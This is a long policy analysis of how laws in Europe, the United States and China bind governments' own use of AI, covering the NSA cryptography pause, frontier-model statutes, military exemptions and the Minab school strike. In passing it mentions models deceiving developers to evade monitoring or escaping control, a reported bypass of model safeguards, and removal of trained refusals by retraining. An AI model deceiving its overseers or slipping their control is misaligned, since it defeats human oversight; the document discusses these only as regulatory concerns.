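Both versions of the case assume that governments are poor judges of their own use of AI. One reason is a conflict of interest, since a state that regulates a capability may also want to use it. Statewatch obtained documents with evidence of this conflict from the AI Act negotiations. An informal body of senior police officers, the European Clearing Board, lobbied the member states to weaken the Act's safeguards. According to one document, the board's work "triggered important changes" in the governments' joint position, including on facial recognition and on whether police must publish which AI systems they use. The police were entitled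 to an opinion, but they were helping to write limits on themselves, mostly out of public view.

A more recent American case is harder to judge. In December 2026, the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, had asked AI companies to stop some of their research on cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure.

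*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the Times report when *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised it.

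On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google had paused as well, citing two unnamed sources in a story reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources also said the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

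The security rationale is serious. Anyone who can break widely used encryption can read private messages and forge digital signatures. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) publicly warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in a podcast. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government should decide who sees what and when.

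Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The statement does not mention a pause. The companies defended this kind of research because it gives defenders time, and argued that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

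The NSA has a conflict of interest because its code-breakers benefit from unfixed weaknesses, while its security staff want everyone to fix them. A first look at the companies' findings would serve both groups. Yet the agency's conduct so far does not suggest that it is hoarding the discoveries. It publicly warned people to replace the vulnerable systems, and VandeHei says the warning came sooner than the companies expected. The discoveries would still have some offensive value, because foreign messages that the NSA has already intercepted would stay readable after their senders switch to better encryption.

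As Reuters describes them, the proposals also restrict companies and their customers without limiting the agency's own research. Critics doubt the restrictions would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the unnamed sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

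The episode is therefore weak evidence that the NSA abused its position, but better evidence of a structural problem. The agency that asks for the limits may also see the results first and has its own uses for them. Outsiders can't tell whether a given restriction protects the public or the agency's advantage. The public could trust the same request more if it came from a body that doesn't break codes.

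### Secret oversight and reluctant states

Defenders of the exemptions can reply that oversight doesn't have to be public, and VandeHei gives them some support. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem. If he is right, the government has the people and facilities to test frontier models in secret.

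But in that arrangement the state inspects companies. For secret oversight to replace public rules for the state, cleared inspectors would have to examine the agency's own systems without answering to its director. To guard against a coup, they would also need to be independent of the head of state, who may be the person they have to stop. Civil-liberties groups further object that, although secret inspectors may prevent some abuses, a traveller whom a secret system wrongly flags will never learn of it and cannot complain. Statewatch argues that turning police methods into state secrets "simply increases impunity".

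The next reply is that states will never accept a rule that binds them all. The history of the AI Act supports this, because France and its allies defeated far milder proposals. But even if a universal rule is infeasible, that is no reason to think the exemption is right. Most of these critics also ask for less than a universal rule. ECNL would have left core defence operations exempt. The limits that Davidson and colleagues propose concern who controls military AI, and a country could adopt most of them alone. Buying from a second supplier costs money and may cause delay, but a country can do it whatever its rivals do. An international rule would be harder, since each state would want proof that the others' secret projects complied.

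Politicians also have a selfish reason to accept domestic limits. A party that expects to lose an election someday does not want its opponents to inherit an army that obeys only the president. That motive is weakest in a leader who doesn't intend to leave office, so legislators have the best chance of passing such limits before such a leader takes power.

### Who decides what the law is

Lawyers often disagree about what the law requires, which is a problem for law-following AI. An agent that defers to the government's lawyers will do what the government wants whenever those lawyers are compliant. In 2002, for example, the US Justice Department secretly advised that harsh interrogation methods were legal, advice it later withdrew. An agent that deferred to the department would have gone along with the interrogations. But an agent that relied on its own reading of the law would give its developer,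 who trained that reading into it, a veto over an elected government. Palmer Luckey's complaint about corporate executives would then apply to the model as well as the contract.

A partial solution is for agents to follow the soldier's rule. They could refuse only plainly illegal orders, such as one to fire on peaceful protesters, and refer doubtful cases to a court or an official outside the chain of command. This would guard against the crudest kind of coup, but would be less effective against a leader who changes the law first or breaks a large plan into steps that each look legal to the agent carrying them out.

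If a law exempts some uses of AI, an agent that follows the law has no reason under it to refuse those uses. For example, an agent in a European intelligence service could run mass facial recognition without having a reason under the AI Act to refuse. It might still have to refuse under other laws, depending on what constitutions, data protection rules and courts already require of the service.

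## The case for regulating developers first

Security agencies usually get their AI models from companies. Some policy researchers would therefore impose safety duties on those companies first and leave the harder task of regulating the agencies for later.

The argument for regulating developers first rests on how they make and distribute frontier models. During training, a model may become misaligned or acquire dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a pathogen. The developer can then copy it at almost no cost for a bank, a school or an army. Testing the model before distributing copies protects all of these customers at once. Under a law on use, regulators would have to check each copy separately, including copies on classified networks that no civilian inspector may enter.

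The argument also relies on the small number of developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training needs such large and visible infrastructure that regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while goods under nuclear export controls have six to 59 manufacturers each. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before a large training run, explain how they protect the model from theft, open their data centres to audits and share safety test results. Governments could deny advanced chips to any company that refused.

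Duties on developers have also been easier to pass, provided they are mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills in the United States failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have covered computing suppliers as well as developers and required a way to shut a model down.

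### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states now have frontier AI laws built on the same template. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York has amended its RAISE Act to match SB 53 more closely, and Illinois adopted its own version in July. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and use SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

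*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk and protects the model's parameters from theft. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

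The framework also has to cover models that the company uses internally but has not released, because a model can escape control or be stolen before it is released. Every three months, or on another schedule, the company sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from these models.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. These incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out.

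| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

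The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and the frontier companies bring in far more. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls transparency alone "insufficient", though it accepts that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both are reasonable views of a first law. But whether developer duties protect state users depends on what developers actually do, and under these laws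 an army gets only as much protection as its supplier has promised.

The laws also do little about governments that train models themselves. Under the bill that rewrote New York's law, only a "person" can be a developer, and the New York State Senate (2026) defined that as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental organization". The bill also exempted Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps fund. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "person" in nearly the same words. California's definitions leave the term open, but a government laboratory would probably escape the heaviest duties because those duties depend on a developer's revenue.

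### Europe's duties on models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document a model's development process, and the EU's AI Office can request that documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

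The EU also gives its regulator more power. The Commission's power to demand access to a model or recall it was due to begin in August 2026, a year after these duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York and Illinois count only nongovernmental bodies as developers, but in the EU a provider can be a "public authority", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

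It is less clear whether the duties still apply when the customer is an army. The military exemption in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", and Recital 24 of the EU AI Act uses the same term. Other parts of Article 2 mention models explicitly. Article 2(1)(a), in INNOQ's *Article 2*, applies the Act to providers of systems and, separately, of general-purpose models. The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. The legislators could have used the same phrase in Article 2(3) if they had wanted to exempt military models too.

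On this reading, Mistral still has to document a public model after the French army becomes a customer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives this some support, arguing that a system provider's duties can be considered separately from the model provider's.

A defence ministry could answer that Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, and that this part of the clause does not distinguish between models and systems. It could add that the model duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market, which may never happen if the company trains the model for a single ministry. No court appears to have settled the point. It makes little difference for a model that is already public, because the duties began with the public release. It matters most for a model sold only to defence ministries, where the wording gives weak support to the claim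 that the duties apply.

### Washington's voluntary tests

The US federal government has no comparable statute, only the voluntary review of frontier models that President Trump set up in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems.
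2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important models may go untested if developers decline to take part or officials define the category too narrowly, and that the review period may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal policy has moved from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. A misaligned model that is poor at hacking might therefore never qualify for testing.

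In August, officials discussed the resulting framework with AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not those from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. The framework exempts American open-weight models, which are the easiest for any government to retrain. The administration had not published the framework by October. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a "de facto" licensing system and asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

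"De facto" is a fair description, because companies have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the tests would be risky, and Anthropic had already learned how abruptly the government could act. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities.

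Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

The episode supports the case for starting with developers, since one letter to one company stopped the use of two frontier models everywhere. But federal agencies regained access to Mythos before the general public did. A government that controls developers can decide who gets a model it considers too dangerous for everyone else, and it may give its own agencies access.

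### Bills before Congress

Two federal bills would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the very largest to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The American AI Security Act, introduced in September, would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

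The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Mills reported on 20 September that none of the year's main federal proposals had reached a floor vote. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A federal law could also change what the states require. All three state laws let a developer meet some or all of their requirements by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

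### Where each duty stops

These laws protect a state user less as a model moves from the developer to a government network. Suppose a large Californian company trains a frontier model, releases it to the public and then sells a version to the Pentagon.

- **Training and internal use.** SB 53 already applies in full. The company must follow its framework, secure the model's parameters and summarise internal risks for the state, whoever the eventual customers are.
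- **Public release.** The company must publish a report on the model, with its risk assessments in summary. If it offers the model in Europe, the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply as well.
- **A government version that the company makes.** SB 53 requires a new report when a developer supplies a "substantially modified version" to a third party, which appears to include the Pentagon. But the company's own framework defines what counts as substantial. The company may also redact the report for national security, and SB 53's exception for lawful federal activity applies.
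- **Changes that the Pentagon makes itself.** The developer's duties do not extend to these changes. Under SB 53 a developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.
- **Use.** None of the developer laws applies to what the Pentagon does with the model.

European law has a similar gap. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that a company or agency that modifies a model becomes its provider only in some cases. The Commission's guidance suggests testing whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An army that fine-tunes a frontier model on its own documents will use far less than that.

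Illinois goes furthest in checking the government version of a model. From 2028, its auditors may see the unredacted versions of what a developer publishes, under security rules that the developer sets. This resembles the closed-door checks that critics of secrecy have proposed for security agencies, although an auditor without a clearance presumably could not see classified material. The audit also covers only the company's compliance with the law, so it would not examine how an agency uses the model.

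### Retraining, building and compelling

Some safety measures survive retraining better than others. If a developer leaves detailed material on nerve agents out of the training data, an army that wants the model to help make them has to supply that knowledge itself. Good security at the developer also keeps protecting the army, because a thief who copies the developer's model could study it for weaknesses. Trained refusals are much easier to remove, and the developer can no longer monitor the model once it moves to a network the developer cannot see. Tests for hidden goals fall in between, since later training may change the behaviour the tests measured.

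Developer duties therefore protect the state from defective products better than they protect the public from state abuse. Careful testing makes accidents less likely, but it will not stop a ministry that wants to use the model for unlawful surveillance.

A state can avoid the developer laws more completely by training its own model. The published examples are well below the frontier. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and training data of 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the parameters times the tokens:

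6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that Abu Dhabi's government funds, trained Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

These are open, civilian projects, so they give little indication of what a security agency might do in secret. Belfield discusses a frontier project that the United States and its allies would run with companies, but it is only a proposal. A training run at that scale would be difficult to hide. In 2024, Belfield expected the largest run possible by 2030 to need five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, and tens of millions of advanced chips. A government could still disguise such a run as ordinary commercial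 work by renting a company's data centre.

A government can also make a company do the work. The Defense Production Act lets a US president require firms to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders. Whether it could be used to make a company train a model without its refusals is an open legal question. A government may not need to compel a company formally, because it can require "any lawful use" terms in its contracts, and the export letter showed that it can take a company's product off the market within days. In the United States, a developer would have a weak defence if it argued that its published framework forbids it to supply an unsafe version, because a valid federal order overrides state law.

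### How long the companies' advantage will last

Supporters of this approach reply that states still depend on a few companies. Belfield argues that no academic group or start-up can raise the money for frontier training. Most ministries would also struggle to hire the engineers, and an agency that strips the safeguards from one model will soon want the company's next one. A company's staff could also warn the authorities about a dangerous project, since California and Illinois protect employees who report catastrophic risks, although New York's law does not.

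For now, the reply is a good answer to the worry that states will build their own models. It is much weaker against retraining, which needs only a small team and modest computing power. It barely addresses compulsion, because a government that compels a company also gets its engineers and chips.

The advantage may not last, either. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators can raise the threshold as training runs grow, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions. A higher threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it also lets models with today's most dangerous capabilities fall below it. Belfield accepts that his scheme would make much less sense if training became far more efficient or developers could spread it across many sites.

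Open-weight models further shorten the wait for a government that can tolerate being some months behind the frontier. For developer duties to protect the public from the state as well as from companies, legislators would have to extend them to any body that trains or substantially retrains a frontier model, including a ministry. New York and Illinois instead wrote their definitions to exclude government bodies.

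## How much law binds state use of AI in Europe, the United States and China

Security agencies exempt from an AI law still have to obey constitutions, data protection law, the law of war and their own internal orders. Defenders of the exemptions say these rules are enough. Whether they are right depends on which rules apply to an agency, who checks compliance, whether the public can see the findings, and what remedies are open to people the agency harms.

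### What European courts have decided

The EU's Court of Justice doesn't let governments escape EU law just by invoking national security. In its leading case, *La Quadrature du Net*, a French digital-rights group of that name challenged a French surveillance law that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications and locations. The law also let the intelligence services make those companies search their traffic automatically for signs of terrorism. In October 2020 the court ruled that EU law applied because France had put the duties on companies. On the same day it reached the same conclusion about British orders to hand bulk data to intelligence agencies.

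The court allowed these methods under certain conditions. A government may order companies to keep everyone's records if it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. The order must be temporary and open to review by a court or independent body. Automated searches are allowed only under a similar threat, and the court set further conditions for them that would suit many AI systems. The models must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each match before the state acts against anyone.

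A 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains*, went further by barring authorities from screening passengers with self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. The court thus limited machine learning in counter-terrorism two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, but the case concerned a scheme under EU law, not a national intelligence programme.

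These rulings affect intelligence agencies through the companies they depend on. If an agency taps a cable with its own equipment, EU data protection law generally doesn't apply. But when the data originally came from an internet provider or the police, Verfassungsblog argues, that law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights do apply, regardless of the AI Act's exemptions. It is less clear whether they also apply when an agency buys an AI model from a company, because the cases concerned companies that had to keep, search or hand over people's data, and a software supplier may never handle any.

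The European Convention on Human Rights covers the rest, since it has no general exclusion for national security. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorised it.

Enforcement depends mostly on national bodies. In France, an independent commission gives an opinion on surveillance requests. After the 2020 ruling, France's highest administrative court kept most of the data retention in place because it judged the threat serious enough, but it told the government to make the commission's objections binding. Since a 2021 change in the law, an objection normally sends the request to that court before surveillance can start. Someone who suspects an agency is watching them can also complain to a special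 panel of the court. The judges read the secret file without showing it to the complainant. If they find nothing unlawful, the complainant never learns whether there was any surveillance.

European intelligence services are therefore bound by law and answer to judges who can see secret information. The public mostly sees judgments and annual reports, and a remedy is of little use to someone who has no reason to suspect a violation.

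### National security, public security and dual use

The AI Act exempts national security but not public security, which covers most policing. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court of Justice treats a threat as one to national security only if it is present or foreseeable and could seriously destabilise the country. Public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. Terrorism can fall under either.

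A developer can't apply this test when it sells a system, because an intelligence service and the police may use the same software. To avoid the Act's requirements for the exempt use, the developer would have to build a separate version, which may not be profitable.

Military systems raise a similar problem when they move into civilian use. Under the Act, a civilian high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks requirements such as data quality and cybersecurity, but a purely military system does not. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who says that checking a system at transfer is too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence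 systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory".

Both can be right, since a system can meet every military standard without anyone having checked what matters in a welfare office. Besliu also reports that no EU institution tracks AI funded by the European Defence Fund after a project ends. The fund has put 18 million euros into a project on military AI that can work with little data. One participant, the German company HENSOLDT, makes computers that can link military sensors to civilian aircraft. HENSOLDT says that nobody has used these products for civilian purposes, so this shows a gap in oversight, not that military AI has reached civilian use.

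### What the AI Act requires of the police, and when

Exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition let the police use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, look for certain victims and missing people, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law has to allow these uses, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each one. In an emergency, the police can start first and ask for approval within 24 hours.

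Police forces register high-risk systems, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence, in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Data protection authorities usually supervise these systems. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, while companies face fines in every member state. A separate EU directive on police data, in effect since 2018, forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law allows them and guarantees the right to human intervention.

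The Act's dates matter here because much of this is not yet in force:

- The bans, including the limits on live facial recognition, have applied since 2 February 2025.
- The duties for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and migration.
- High-risk systems that public authorities had already put into use before those duties begin have until 2 August 2030, unless someone changes their design significantly before then.

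For the next few years, people in Europe who are wrongly flagged by a police algorithm will have to rely mainly on data protection law and the courts.

### American directives and memoranda

The United States has more rules written specifically for security agencies' AI than the EU does, though a president can change most of them.

For civilian agencies, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it and have trained people oversee it. People who lose a benefit because of the system should have a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

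The best-known US rule on military AI is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They assess whether the weapon will work as intended when an adversary tries to interfere with it, and whether operators can stop it if it fails. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

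The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and some weapons that need more human control. It doesn't require the same senior review for software that only recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer has just a minute to decide and nearly always agrees.

The framework under the 2024 national security memorandum barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The president rescinded both the memorandum and the framework in June 2026. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes still apply, so spying on someone purely for their political speech is no more lawful than before. But the agencies lost a rule that applied those principles to AI and told officials what to check in advance.

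Inspectors general, congressional committees and, for some surveillance, a secret court can examine classified programmes. Ordinary people have much weaker options. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to. Almost nobody can show this, because the government keeps its targets secret. European courts are more willing to hear such cases without proof of interception.

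### Chinese law on state organs

Article 33 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 explicitly applies the law to "state organs", which include ministries and the police. Under Article 34, they may handle personal information only within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. Data protection law therefore binds the Chinese state, even though the generative AI rules in force do not cover internal state use.

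The exceptions are broad, however. Article 35 requires state organs to tell people when they handle their data, unless another law requires secrecy or telling them would impede the organ's duties. A police force that runs facial recognition on a crowd can easily claim the second exception, and it initially decides for itself whether the exception applies. Article 26 requires clear signs for cameras and identification equipment in public places and limits them to what public security requires, but the police would cite public security as their reason for using them.

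The law also penalizes companies and state organs differently. For serious violations, a company can face a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or five percent of its annual revenue. When a state organ breaks the law, Article 68 sets no fine. Instead, the organ's superior body or the data protection authorities order it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible are disciplined. These supervisors are themselves part of the government. The internet regulator, which coordinates data protection, also answers to the Communist Party leadership, so it is hardly an independent check on the security services.

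In China, people can sue government bodies over administrative decisions, and some win. But courts cannot hear cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, or about steps police take under the criminal procedure law. China's best-known lawsuit over facial recognition ended with an order to delete the plaintiff's data, but it was against a safari park rather than a government body.

### Real limits on data sharing, and whom they protect

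Some scholars think that outsiders exaggerate the Chinese state's freedom of action. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) uses procurement contracts to test the common belief that the government gives AI companies free access to surveillance data, and finds strict limits. When Yitu supplied facial recognition to a branch of the Shanghai railway police, it had to hand over its custom source code without keeping a copy, return all data and delete it from its own systems. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government sets a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if the company fails to return and destroy data when the contract ends.

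These findings challenge research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese AI firms became more innovative after winning public security contracts and attributed much of this to data access. Cheng and Lim suggest that government money and the work of adapting products to police needs could explain the same pattern. Their evidence shows the contracts' terms but not whether firms obey them, and they don't rule out informal data sharing. The evidence also comes from too few contracts and interviews to show how common such terms are.

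Even if firms obey every clause, the contracts do little to protect people from state surveillance. They protect the government's control of the data, which does constrain the alliance between state and industry. For example, they stop Yitu from using an image of a traveller's face to improve a shop camera, but they place no limit on what the railway police do with that image.

Companies also influence the rules. SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei have helped write national AI standards, according to Cheng and Lim, and local governments compete for AI firms with subsidies. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu also find, from case studies of content rules and the protection of children online, that businesses and public opinion shape the rules alongside the state. They leave politically sensitive uses, such as surveillance, for separate study. *China's Strategy for Global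 AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes Chinese AI policymaking as "highly contested". These findings are good evidence that no single leader dictates every rule. But they mostly concern rules for companies, and a firm that sells cameras to the police has little reason to lobby for limits on how the police use them.

### What China publishes about military AI

Military AI is the least visible part of the Chinese system. Article 54 of the Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the armed forces. China has published no directive comparable to the US military's Directive 3000.09. If its army has internal rules on when an AI system may select a target, outsiders don't know their contents.

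China has published diplomatic papers instead. In 2021 it called on states to keep weapons under human control and to follow the law of war. A 2022 paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, act with no human involvement, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning on their own. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on them would restrict China very little. The papers also contain no orders to individual commanders.

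Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires weapon reviews. The protocol binds China but not the United States, which signed it but never ratified it. China publishes little about how it carries out these reviews. In practice, only the military and the party leadership can check compliance, and a victim would have no obvious place to complain. The Chinese army may have strict internal rules, since armies generally want weapons they can control, but outsiders cannot rely on those rules.

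### The strike on a school in Minab

The war in Iran tests how these other rules work when something goes wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ slightly.

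The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project from 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

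The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the attack. President Trump first blamed Iran (The Intercept, 2026). In May the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

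### What AI did and didn't do

The best-supported claim is that the target data was years out of date. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building as a military target. The building once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed blue and pink walls and a painted sports field. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of US reporting.

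Officials have also confirmed that AI helped process intelligence and identify potential targets in the campaign, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes. That doesn't establish what AI did in the Minab school strike, and accounts of its role in that strike conflict.

In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. The base was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have revealed the school. Just Security also reported that officials considered an AI error unlikely.

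Later reports described a larger role for AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, according to CCTV's September summary. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

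Most of this is consistent. People created the false entry, and the software may have carried it into a strike plan without anyone carefully rechecking it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI turned bad intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

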